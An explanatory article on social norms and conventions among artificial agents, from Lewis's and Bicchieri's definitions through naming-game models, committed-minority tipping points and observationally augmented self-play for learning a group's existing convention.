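# How artificial agents learn existing social norms, and how new conventions form among them

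## What is the difference between learning a norm and forming a convention?

Social norms and conventions are shared rules of behaviour that people follow largely because others do. They cover things like the meaning of words, which side of the road to drive on and how close to stand to a stranger. Artificial agents (programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on it to pursue a goal) encounter these rules when they deal with people, and they need rules when they deal with one another. An agent can come to follow a shared rule by learning one that a community already has, or by taking part in a group that settles on one where none existed. Philosophers and economists developed most of the vocabulary for this with humans in mind, and their standard example is driving.

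Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each has to keep left or keep right, and they have no chance to talk. If both keep left they pass safely, and the same goes if both keep right. If one keeps left and the other right, they collide. Score a safe pass as 1 and a collision as 0, with driver A's payoff written first:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
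| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by matching the others and there is more than one way to match. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Both drivers keeping left is one, since a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and both keeping right is another for the same reason. (Strictly there is a third, in which each driver tosses a fair coin. Neither can then do better than an average of 1/2, but they crash half the time, and nobody would call that a rule of the road.)

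We cannot tell from the payoffs whether a society keeps left or right. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves the numbers unchanged, so any argument from the numbers for keeping left works equally well for keeping right. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the general point that even players who know the game, and know that the others are rational, usually cannot deduce which equilibrium to play. They need expectations about each other, which have to come from outside the table, for instance from precedent or an explicit agreement.

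### Conventions, norms and sanctions

A convention, as the word is used from here on, is a regularity that members of a group follow because they expect the others to, where another regularity would have served as well or nearly as well. The idea goes back to David Hume, but the modern version is David Lewis's, from his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis considers a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation. In the final version of his definition, R is a convention when:

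1. nearly all members follow R;
2. nearly all expect the others to follow it;
3. nearly all rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same order;
4. nearly all want each further person to follow R, given that most already do;
5. nearly all would feel the same way about some rival regularity R′, incompatible with R, if most people followed that one instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause requires more than an equilibrium does. A driver in France wants to keep right herself, and she also wants oncoming cars to keep right. The fifth clause requires the regularity to be arbitrary.

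Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional, though none of them knows of an alternative. Critics also dispute the common-knowledge condition, and *The Rules We Live By* drops it for conventions already in place, requiring only that each person expects the others to keep conforming and prefers to do the same. This looser definition suits artificial agents better because many of them are simple programs that cannot represent what another agent knows.

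A social norm is a rule, often backed by sanctions, that people prefer to follow if they hold two expectations, which Bicchieri calls empirical and normative. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think I ought to follow it. In her account, a norm exists in a population if enough people know the rule and have this conditional preference, so unlike a convention, it can exist while nobody obeys it.

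Conventions and norms also solve different problems. Bicchieri argues that conventions solve coordination games, whereas norms deal with mixed-motive games, in which interests conflict but everybody could gain by cooperating. Her main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

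If one of the players accepts a norm of cooperation and both of her expectations hold, her ranking of the outcomes changes to mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. If both players rank the outcomes this way, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose, for illustration, that the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to her, and that she believes the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* to her and defecting is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she cooperates when *p* is above one half. A few defections can push her estimate below one half. This fits a common laboratory finding that cooperation in repeated games starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

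A sanction is a cost or a sign of disapproval imposed on someone for breaking a rule. Some researchers treat a norm as roughly a convention with sanctions added, but in Bicchieri's account some norms have no enforcement at all. The sanctions that do exist for social norms are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism. Some people obey only because they fear punishment, some want to please, and others think the expectation is fair and would obey even if no one were watching.

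For someone who builds agents, it is useful to know where the penalty for a violation comes from. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) explains this with pedestrians. If you walk on the left when everyone else keeps right, you bump into people, so the penalty follows automatically. If you stop in the middle of the street to chat with a friend, the crowd flows round you, and there is no penalty unless somebody tells you to move. An agent that learns from rewards will therefore incur the first kind of penalty in any faithful simulation of a street, but the second only if the simulation includes others who react to the violation.

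The line between conventions and norms is blurry, and the driving example has features of both. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor hold that conventions carry an "ought" from the start, which Lewis's definition leaves out. Lewis had already argued that a person who breaks an established convention acts against everyone's preferences, including his own, so others will tend to reproach him and the convention will tend to become a norm. Gilbert answers that a tendency is not part of what a convention is. Whoever is right about the concept, the tendency Lewis described is easy to see on the road, where people blame a driver on the wrong side for endangering others. *The Rules We Live By* accordingly treats traffic rules as conventions that have turned into social norms, and the payoff table above captures only their conventional part.

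### Fitting in and agreeing

Acquisition and emergence differ in what counts as success. In acquisition, the community already has a norm, and an agent succeeds by learning to follow it. An agent that consistently keeps left has still failed if the community keeps right. In emergence, no norm is set in advance, and a group succeeds when its members agree, whatever they agree on. "Emergence" has its usual technical sense here, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction among its parts and that the individual parts do not explain.

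The same trained agents can pass one test and fail the other. To show how, we need to extend the driving game, because its table covers only a single moment. In real traffic, what a car does now changes where everyone is a second later. A Markov game is a game played over many steps. It has a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. A strategy in such a game is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. In an equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to all the others.

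Self-play means training agents by having them interact with copies of themselves or with others trained alongside them. It has worked very well in games such as Go, and Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why. When two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy in that kind of game is safe against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to traffic. Cars that train together in a simulator may learn never to hit each other and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. They have formed a convention that works within their group but makes them dangerous among drivers who follow a different one.

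This contrast cuts across the one between conventions and norms, which gives four cases:

| | Acquired from a community | Emerging in a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | A visitor to England learns to drive on the left | Prisoners of war come to use cigarettes as money |
| **Social norm** | A newcomer abroad learns not to stare at passers-by | People who have routinely avoided smoking begin to disapprove of it and to blame those who smoke |

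The visitor to England has the easiest task, since they can see every car driving on the left. In the prison camps, nobody ordered the prisoners to use cigarettes as money. The prisoners needed a common medium of exchange, and cigarettes worked once enough people would accept them.

A norm against staring is hard to learn by observation. In a community that obeys it, nobody stares, and a newcomer cannot tell whether staring is prohibited or people simply have no interest in it. Bicchieri thinks that people can learn uncodified rules of this sort only by trial and error. She also retells a case from Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people close to starvation. Turnbull reported that they hunted alone and in secret to escape the duty to share a catch, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour later. An agent that copied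 their behaviour would learn to hunt alone but miss the norm of reciprocity that explained why they did so.

Avoiding smoking can begin as a mere regularity, with people in a group not smoking for their own reasons. Once a consensus against smoking forms, the group also blames those who smoke. Norms can form quickly, and people can learn them quickly too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that new norms often appear within a short time among complete strangers, and that adults pick up new ones with little trouble when they marry or change jobs. This evidence counts against Talcott Parsons's older sociological theory that people absorb norms through long socialisation starting in infancy, which would suggest that norms change very gradually.

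### Two research traditions

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact, divide the subject differently. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, describe two strands. One treats norms as explicit prescriptions, often written in a logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and enforced by sanctions, institutions or designated authorities. Its researchers study how agents reason about such rules, adopt them or devise new ones. The other strand treats norms as regularities that arise from repeated local interaction, and counts a norm as having emerged once a sufficient share of the agents follow it. The paper's model belongs to the second strand. Each ordinary agent holds one of two states and adopts whichever is more common among its neighbours, now and in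 its recent memory, and the model includes no punishment or approval.

Much of what this second strand calls "norm emergence" is therefore convention formation in the terms used here, and Shymanski and colleagues say they use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably. The two strands also do not correspond neatly to acquisition and emergence. An agent that works out a community's unwritten rule by watching is learning something that already exists, so it falls outside the second strand. It also fits the first strand awkwardly, because nobody has given it an explicit rule.

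Agreement is also not enough to show that a group has a convention, because a convention needs agents that would switch if the rest switched. Mellema and colleagues give the example of simulated pedestrians who are all programmed to prefer walking on the right. They behave exactly as if they had a convention. But if all but one were reprogrammed to prefer the left, the last would keep walking on the right, into the crowd, because its preference never depended on what the others did. Mellema and colleagues suggest instead giving the pedestrians a preference for walking in straight lines without bumping into anyone, which can lead them to keep right or to keep left.

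The example matters most for language-model agents. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and a language-model agent is such a model prompted to act repeatedly, usually with a record of past interactions in its prompt. Simple simulated agents can start with no preference for left or right, but a language model has already been trained on descriptions of traffic law, table manners, queueing and many kinds of behaviour that people disapprove of, and quite possibly on the coordination games that researchers use as tests. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which populations of these agents formed shared conventions, and other work that found such agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations.

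Suppose a dozen language-model agents play the driving game and all end up on the right. By the test of success this is emergence, because they had no existing community to fit in with. But most of the world drives on the right, and the agents may have learned to favour that side from human-written training text before the game began. Surrounding one of them with left-hand drivers would show whether it adjusts to its neighbours, but not why the majority first chose the right.

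## How does a group with no shared rule arrive at one?

A group can settle on a convention even if its members know nothing about human customs, never discuss the matter and have no one directing them. Computer scientists, economists and physicists have shown how this happens in models, mostly using agents simple enough to simulate by hand. The agents meet in pairs, act, and adjust their later behaviour based on what happened, without aiming for agreement across the whole group.

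### Repeating what has worked

One simple rule is to keep doing whatever has worked best so far. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, use a version called "highest cumulative reward", in which each agent adds up the reward it has received from each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a safe pass on the road scores 1 and a collision scores −1. An agent has kept left ten times, with four safe passes and six collisions, and has kept right three times, with two safe passes and one collision. Its totals are −2 for left and 1 for right, so next time it keeps right. If collisions scored 0, the totals would be 4 and 2, and the agent would stay on the left, where it crashes more than half the time. So the rule works better when failures lower the total, or when agents forget old results, so that past successes stop counting.

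Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this rule eventually brings the population to a convention in a certain class of games, and they derived a lower bound on how efficiently it does so. In their simulations of the basic coordination game, the amount of memory and the frequency of updating had subtle effects.

Agents with no initial leaning end up on the same side because each does better by joining the majority. Suppose that by chance 60% keep left. An agent who keeps left then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and one who keeps right earns −0.2. Agents on the right start to switch, which enlarges the majority and widens the gap in payoffs. At an exact 50–50 split, both sides earn the same average payoff, but in a finite group a random run of encounters soon upsets the balance. All the models below rely on some version of this feedback, but they differ in what the agents remember and how much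 it takes to change their behaviour.

In a 1993 model by the economist H. Peyton Young, agents look at how others have behaved rather than at their own earnings. Each agent samples some recent encounters and picks the action that would do best against that sample, but occasionally picks a different one by mistake. A convention that everybody followed would last forever if nobody made mistakes. Because agents do make them, the group occasionally switches to another convention, and some conventions are easier to leave than others.

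Suppose that matching on the right is worth 2, matching on the left is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. An agent who sees a fraction *x* of its sample keeping right expects a payoff of 2*x* from keeping right and 1 − *x* from keeping left, so it keeps right when *x* is above one third. Mistakes in more than a third of the sample are therefore enough to dislodge a left-hand convention, but dislodging a right-hand one takes mistakes in more than two thirds. When mistakes are rare, the larger number is far less likely to occur, so over a long period the group spends nearly all its time on the right. When both sides are equally good, as in the original driving game, mistakes favour neither side.

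Agents can also learn by reinforcement, or trial and error from rewards. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) credits Sen and Airiau (2007) with first putting such learners into a population where each one learns from encounters with many partners rather than one fixed opponent. The simplest reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action and, after trying one, moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose it moves halfway and its estimates for left and right both start at 0. A safe pass on the left gives a payoff of 1, which raises the estimate for left to 0.5. A collision there on the next try gives −1, which lowers it to −0.25. The estimate for right is still 0, so the agent now tries the right. This kind of learning needs very little information. In Yang and colleagues'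 model, an agent sees only its own action and payoff.

Some conventions assign people different roles. When two cars approach a junction from neighbouring roads, one has to wait while the other goes, so the drivers need a rule for who waits, such as yielding to the car on the left. In *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, reinforcement learners play a Markov game in which they have to try again if they fail to resolve a conflict of this kind. Conventions emerge, but their stability and efficiency depend on the payoffs.

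A group may also settle on a poor convention. Yang and colleagues describe a game with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, and random payoffs. If the two possible payoffs in each case are equally likely, a pair that matches on *a* or on *c* averages 10, and a pair that matches on *b* averages 7. But *a* against *c* averages −30, and *b* against either of the others averages 0. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, *a* and *c* each earn about −6.7 on average, and *b* earns about 2.3. Agents who trust their early experience will therefore drift towards *b*, although they would all be better off playing *a*.

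### The naming game

Drivers choose between two sides of the road, but people who need a name for something can invent any word they like. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues reduced this problem to about the simplest model that still works, building on an earlier naming game by Luc Steels, one of the co-authors. Each agent has an inventory of words for a single object, and all the inventories start empty. One game goes like this:

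1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word chosen at random from its inventory. If it has none, it invents one and stores it.
3. If the hearer already has that word, the game is a success, and both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

The games continue until every agent has the same single word. The agents keep no score of which words have worked. Here is one possible run with four agents, who invent the words "ba" and "ko":

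| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | ba (new) | failure | ba | ba | – | – |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | ko (new) | failure | ba | ba | ko | ko |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | ba | failure | ba | ba | ko, ba | ko |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | ko | failure | ba, ko | ba | ko, ba | ko |
| 5 | 3 → 1 | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ko |
| 6 | 1 → 4 | ba | failure | ba | ba | ba | ko, ba |
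| 7 | 2 → 4 | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ba |

Game 5 did most to decide which word the group adopted. Agent 3 knew both words and said "ba" by chance, since nothing about the words themselves favoured it. If it had said "ko", agent 1 would have known that word too, and three of the four agents would have been left with only "ko".

The agents are certain to agree eventually. Whatever words they know, one agent could happen to speak twice to each of the others and say the same word every time. A hearer who lacks the word learns it the first time and deletes all its other words the second time. For *N* agents this takes 2(*N* − 1) games, or six games for four agents. The sequence is unlikely, but its probability *p* is above zero. The chance that the group still disagrees after *k* blocks of that length is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

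The proof does not show how long agreement takes, so Baronchelli and colleagues ran simulations, including 3,000 runs with 1,000 agents. At first nearly every game fails, and the agents accumulate words. The number of different words for one object peaks at about *N*/2 on average, or about 500 with 1,000 agents. This is because about half the agents play their first game as speakers with an empty inventory and have to invent a word.

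The total number of words in all the inventories peaks later, at a value proportional to *N*^(3/2). The exponent follows from a rough calculation. Let *n* be the average number of words per agent at the peak. About *N*/2 different words are in circulation, so a hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2*n*/*N*. A failed game adds one word to the total, and a successful one removes about 2*n*. Most games still fail at this stage, so the average gain is close to one word per game, while the average loss is about 2*n* × 2*n*/*N*. Gains and losses are equal at the peak, so *n* is proportional to the square root of *N*, and the total for all *N* agents is proportional to *N*^(3/2).

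The number of games before consensus grows at the same rate. A group 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. For most of that time, the share of successful games after *t* games is about 3*t*/*N*², so 1,000 agents who have played 10,000 games still succeed only 3% of the time. Then one word becomes more common than the others, games with that word succeed more often, each success makes the two agents delete their other words, and the group abruptly reaches agreement. This final change takes up a smaller share of the total time in larger groups.

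Agreement in the naming game depends on agents continuing to pick up new words after a success, even though each success makes two agents drop their other words. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who have also run the game with language models, point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that agents who locked in the first word that worked would obstruct global agreement, since different pairs start with different words. In a group of four, one pair might be stuck with "ba" and the other with "ko" forever.

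### What people do

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, had people play an online naming game in which partners tried to give the same name to a person in a picture. Players earned rewards for matching their partner, but they had no incentive to reach a group-wide agreement and no information about how close the group was to one. One of the groups had almost 100 members, according to The Durango Herald.

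The researchers varied who could meet whom. Players who kept meeting the same few neighbours tended to reach local agreements, while a single name took over when anybody could meet anybody. A hypothetical ring of 24 players shows why. Each player meets only the two people beside them. Twelve players in a row say "Mary", and the other twelve say "Anna". Only the four players at the two borders meet somebody who uses the other name, and even they match half the time, so most players have no reason to change. If the same 24 people meet at random, each fails to match in about half of their encounters, and once either name gains a small lead, the feedback described above begins.

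This is good evidence that people can form a convention without leaders, institutions or a view of the whole group, but other kinds of agreement may not form this way. In the simulation of political opinions in *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, local coordination without institutional influence did not lead to a shared opinion. The paper cautions against comparing such studies too freely, because some use words and others use drawings or opinions. Another difference is that people probably care more about their politics than about what to call a stranger in a photograph.

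More information does not necessarily help either. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching game first designed for baboons. The pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours and used them to decide which to choose whenever two colours came up together. Pairs with more information, such as a view of the partner's screen or an explanation of the task, took longer to form a convention. Pairs who were later allowed to see each other's screens kept using their ranking, even though looking at the partner's screen might have been easier.

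### Overturning a convention

Most models treat consensus as permanent, but Baronchelli notes in *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) that real agreement can be fragile. Attitudes to unmarried couples living together, for instance, have changed within a few decades. One possible cause of such shifts is a committed minority, meaning group members who stick to one option whatever the others do.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each interaction, two anonymous players typed a name for a face, which stayed the same throughout. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could drop below zero. Both then saw what the other had typed. Once almost everyone in the group used the same name, a few confederates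 of the researchers began entering a different one and stuck to it until the end.

In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and all five attempts failed. Some ordinary players switched for a while, but by the last round only 6% of them, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary players adopted the new name each time. Between 72% and 100% of them did so in groups with minorities of 25% to 27%, and all of them did in the group with a minority of 31%. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one of the five matched pairs of groups, the successful group had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

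Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal constant, but their model predicts a similar figure. It uses Young's decision rule without the mistakes. Each agent remembers the last *M* names it has heard and says the most common one. With *M* at about 12, this rule correctly predicted some 80% of the players' choices in their data. In simulations with *M* = 12 and at least 1,000 agents, the old convention collapses once the committed share passes 24.2%.

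Seven years earlier, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) had calculated a much lower threshold for the naming game in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. Their model has only two words, and everyone starts with the old one except the committed agents, who always say the new one. In a very large group where anyone can meet anyone, the threshold is 9.8%. At that point the share of agents who hold only the old word drops abruptly from about 65% to zero.

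The two models differ only in how ordinary agents choose what to say, so that difference must account for the gap. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent adds the new word to its inventory the first time it hears it. If it hears the new word again before the old one next succeeds, it deletes the old one, so two well-timed encounters are enough to convert it. In Centola and colleagues' model, an agent with a memory of 12 has to hear the new name in at least seven of its last 12 encounters before it prefers that name.

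At the start, only the committed agents use the new name. If they make up 10% of the group, an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of hearing the new name twice in a row, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of hearing it at least seven times in 12. At 25%, the chance of at least seven in 12 rises to about 1 in 70. Agents then switch to the new name a few at a time, and each switch makes the next more likely. Longer memories raise the threshold further. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it is above 10% even when agents remember only four encounters, and it reaches 40% when they remember 100.

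The human results favour the model with memory, since a minority of 21%, about twice the threshold in Xie and colleagues' model, still failed to change the group's convention. The experiment's length, about 45 rounds on average, probably does not explain this failure. Above the threshold in Xie and colleagues' model, the time to consensus grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so groups of 20 to 30 should have switched fairly quickly.

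Neither threshold is an absolute limit. The committed agents never change, so the group can settle permanently only when everyone has joined them. Below the threshold, everyone still joins eventually, but Xie and colleagues found that the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents. A handful of committed agents might convert a small group by luck, but converting a large one would take longer than a human lifetime.

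The threshold also depends on which option agents prefer and how much the committed minority communicates. In Centola and colleagues' model, a committed minority of less than 10% can succeed if agents value the new option twice as much as the old one. A minority can still succeed if that preference is reversed. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) simulated populations in which some people communicate more than others, and found that very active campaigners could succeed with about a tenth as many people as randomly chosen committed agents needed. Partisan divisions between communities made it harder for the campaigners to succeed.

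Groups of reinforcement learners can be influenced in the same way. Yang and colleagues review several studies in which researchers placed a few agents with a fixed strategy in a much larger network of learners and steered which convention emerged. In one study, a small number of these agents replaced a convention that was already established when they were added. A designer could use this method to move a group towards a better rule, but a few faulty or malicious agents could also move it towards a worse one.

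### Movement and time

Shymanski and colleagues, whose agents follow the majority of their neighbours, let the committed agents move around a grid or a network of mostly local links with a few long-range ones. At each step, a committed agent may swap places with an ordinary neighbour, but ordinary agents don't otherwise move. When nobody moved, the committed minority needed to be between 28% and 40% of the population, depending on the network. When each committed agent had a 10% chance of moving at each step, the threshold was between 12% and 18%. On these figures, movement reduced the threshold by a factor of two or three, not by the order of magnitude that Shymanski and colleagues describe.

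Movement helps because it sometimes brings several committed agents together around an ordinary one. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, an ordinary agent without memory switches only if at least three of them have the new convention. Committed agents who are spread out evenly and never move will rarely have three of their number next to the same agent, but if they wander, this sometimes happens by chance. Once four converts form a two-by-two block, they can keep the new convention without further help, because each has two neighbours with the new convention and two with the old, and an agent doesn't switch when there is a tie.

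Shymanski and colleagues also found that the threshold falls the longer the simulation runs. In many set-ups, the minority always won everyone over if it had enough time. A tipping point such as 15% therefore means little unless we know how long the minority had, so they measured how long full adoption takes instead. In their fitted formula, doubling the committed share cuts that time to roughly a third. A longer memory lengthens it, though each extra step of memory adds less than the one before. Group size, which they varied from 100 to 1,600, made almost no difference to the threshold.

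### Matching without obligation

In nearly all of these models, an agent that departs from the convention only loses a payoff or fails to communicate, and then it adjusts. In Bicchieri's terms, the agents have something like empirical expectations, since they track what others do, but no normative expectations. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their agents also lack values, a sense that rules are legitimate, and respect for authority.

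The human experiment on committed minorities has a similar gap, because players could not tell who their partner was and so could not reproach anyone or refuse to play with them. In ordinary life somebody would have complained, since the confederates cost the other players money every time they typed the wrong name. The figure of about 25% therefore applies to a convention that nobody could defend in these ways. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to established behaviour can add resistance, and they model it as a fixed preference for the old option.

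Unlike a fixed preference, sanctions would weaken as fewer agents imposed them. Suppose that a match is worth 1 and a mismatch nothing, and that everyone who follows the old convention fines each deviator they meet an amount *s*. If a share *x* of the group has switched, the new option earns *x* − *s*(1 − *x*) on average, and the old one earns 1 − *x*. An agent gains by switching only when *x* is above (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s*). With no fine, that threshold is half the group. With a fine of 1 it is two thirds, and with a fine of 8 it is nine tenths. The fines therefore protect an established rule well, although these agents would still obey it only because deviating lowers their payoff.

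## How can an agent learn the convention of a group it is about to join?

Agents that learn by self-play often coordinate perfectly with their training partners but poorly with everyone else. Researchers detect this with cross-play, in which they test agents with partners from a separate training run. If agents from two runs of the same program that differ only in their random numbers cannot work together, they will probably do no better with people.

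Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this kind of test on a small traffic game. Ten agents drive around a grid, and each sees only its immediate surroundings and where its goal lies. An agent gains 1 for reaching its goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. The rewards favour neither side of the road. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent moved into a group with the opposite convention earned much less than it had in its own group, although its driving skill had not changed.

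The agent lacked only one fact about its new group, which it could have learned by watching. But a few observations teach an agent very little about how to drive, so it needs a way to combine them with practice.

### Practice with a few observations

The simplest way to use observations is behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded actions by supervised learning, with no reward from the task. The agent does badly in situations unlike the recorded ones, and a small set of recordings leaves out most situations. Self-play covers far more situations but may settle on a different convention from the group's. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, combines self-play with behavioural cloning.

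The agent has a simulator of the game and a small set *D* of observations from the real group. Each observation pairs a state *s* with the action *a* that a member of the group took there. Ideally, the agent would search through all the equilibria of the game for the one that best explains these actions:

maximise Σ log π(*a* | *s*) over the pairs in *D*, on condition that every agent's policy is a best response to the others'.

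Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The condition makes a few observations much more informative. A driver who could choose a side separately on each of 100 roads would have 2^100 possible policies, and would learn nothing about the other 99 roads from seeing a car keep left on one. If the driver knows that the group keeps left everywhere or right everywhere, seeing one car is enough to learn which side to use on all 100.

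In a complex game nobody can list all the equilibria, so Lerer and Peysakhovich approximate the search. They run ordinary self-play but train each agent *i* to maximise a sum:

expected reward + λ Σ log π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*)

The second term is the log-likelihood of the observed actions, weighted by λ. The penalty for an observed action is 0.11λ if the agent gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6λ if the agent gives it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore favours policies that earn rewards in the simulator and agree with what the real group did.

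The extra term can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all A and all B. But if one agent has to choose A every time, the other four can settle on B, and that split is then stable. Shrinking λ towards zero during training removes this risk, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

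### Why the observations help

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current policy. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies that lead to it. In the theorem, the observations affect only the players' initial policies, which take the recorded action in every state that *D* contains.

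The theorem holds for games with strategic complements, in which the closer one player comes to following a convention, the closer the other player's best response is to following it too. In these games, observations of a convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

In a simple example, two drivers share three roads, and switching sides between roads is so awkward that each does best to keep to the side the other uses on most of them. If the first driver starts with left, right, right, the second responds with right everywhere, and both end up on the right. One observation of the real group keeping left on the second road changes the first driver's starting policy to left, left, right. The second driver's best response is then left everywhere, and both end up on the left. An observation from the first road would have changed nothing,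 because the first driver's starting policy was already left there.

The proof generalises this example. If a starting policy leads to the convention, so does any policy closer to the convention, because every round of best responses preserves this order. The second half of the proof starts with a policy that doesn't lead to the convention and corrects it one state at a time until it matches the convention. One of these corrections must move the policy into the convention's basin of attraction, and an observation of that state would have had the same effect.

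This result covers only two players with deterministic policies, in games where taking turns in this way always reaches an equilibrium. It does not cover neural networks, which have no table of states where a designer could overwrite one entry. The practical method therefore uses the observations throughout training and has to be justified by experiments.

### Traffic, codes and stags

In the traffic game, 20 observations, two from each of the group's ten agents, were enough to guide a new agent's training to the side of the road the group used. The new agent then earned nearly as much reward as one that had trained with the group from the beginning. An agent trained only to copy the same 20 observations did not learn to drive competently.

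In the second experiment, on language, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to move to it. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, and both agents get more reward the closer the listener gets to the goal. They need only three symbols, but there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so pairs that train separately almost never share a code. A new speaker could learn an existing code by cloning alone, since it only has to match three landmarks with three symbols. A new listener also has to learn how to move, and cloning failed badly in that role with fewer than about 1,000 observations. Observationally augmented self-play succeeded in both roles with relatively few observations.

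In the third experiment, a version of the Stag Hunt, one convention was better than the other. Two agents move around an eight-by-eight grid that contains two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1. Stepping on the stag earns each agent 5, but only if they do it together. If the partner turns up with probability *p*, going for the stag earns 5*p* on average, which is more than the guaranteed 1 from a plant only when *p* is above one fifth. Early in training the agents move almost at random and *p* is close to zero. Agents trained by self-play therefore didn't learn to hunt together in any run.

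To create a group that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents with altered rewards, in which plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1. New agents then trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of observations of these hunters. They often learned to hunt, and they earned more than pairs that had trained together without observations. The observations led the new agents to a better equilibrium than they would have found by themselves, whereas in traffic the observations only helped agents choose between equally good conventions.

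All three experiments assume that the group has settled into a stable equilibrium. This was true because each group consisted of agents that had finished training. The assumption would fail for a group halfway through replacing one convention with another, because the observations would come from both. It can also fail for a rule that people follow only because others would object, if the simulator leaves out those objections. Learning from such objections is a separate problem.

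### Watching without knowing why

Each observation in this method needs both an action and the situation that prompted it. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, point out that the situation can be hard to observe. A French driver arriving in England can see that cars keep left, but not what each driver saw in the mirror beforehand. Their method adds unpaired data, which are records of group members' actions without the situations that prompted them.

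They add a second neural network, a discriminator, that learns to distinguish the group's recorded actions from the new agent's. The agent learns to produce actions that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the group's. The full training objective combines reward from self-play, agreement with the few paired observations, and success against the discriminator.

Unpaired data rule out policies with the wrong overall mix of actions. With ten equally likely situations and two actions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies. If the group takes each action half the time, 252 of them have the right mix. If it takes one action nine times in ten, only ten do. If it always takes the same action, as with keeping left, only one does, so the unpaired data are enough to identify the policy.

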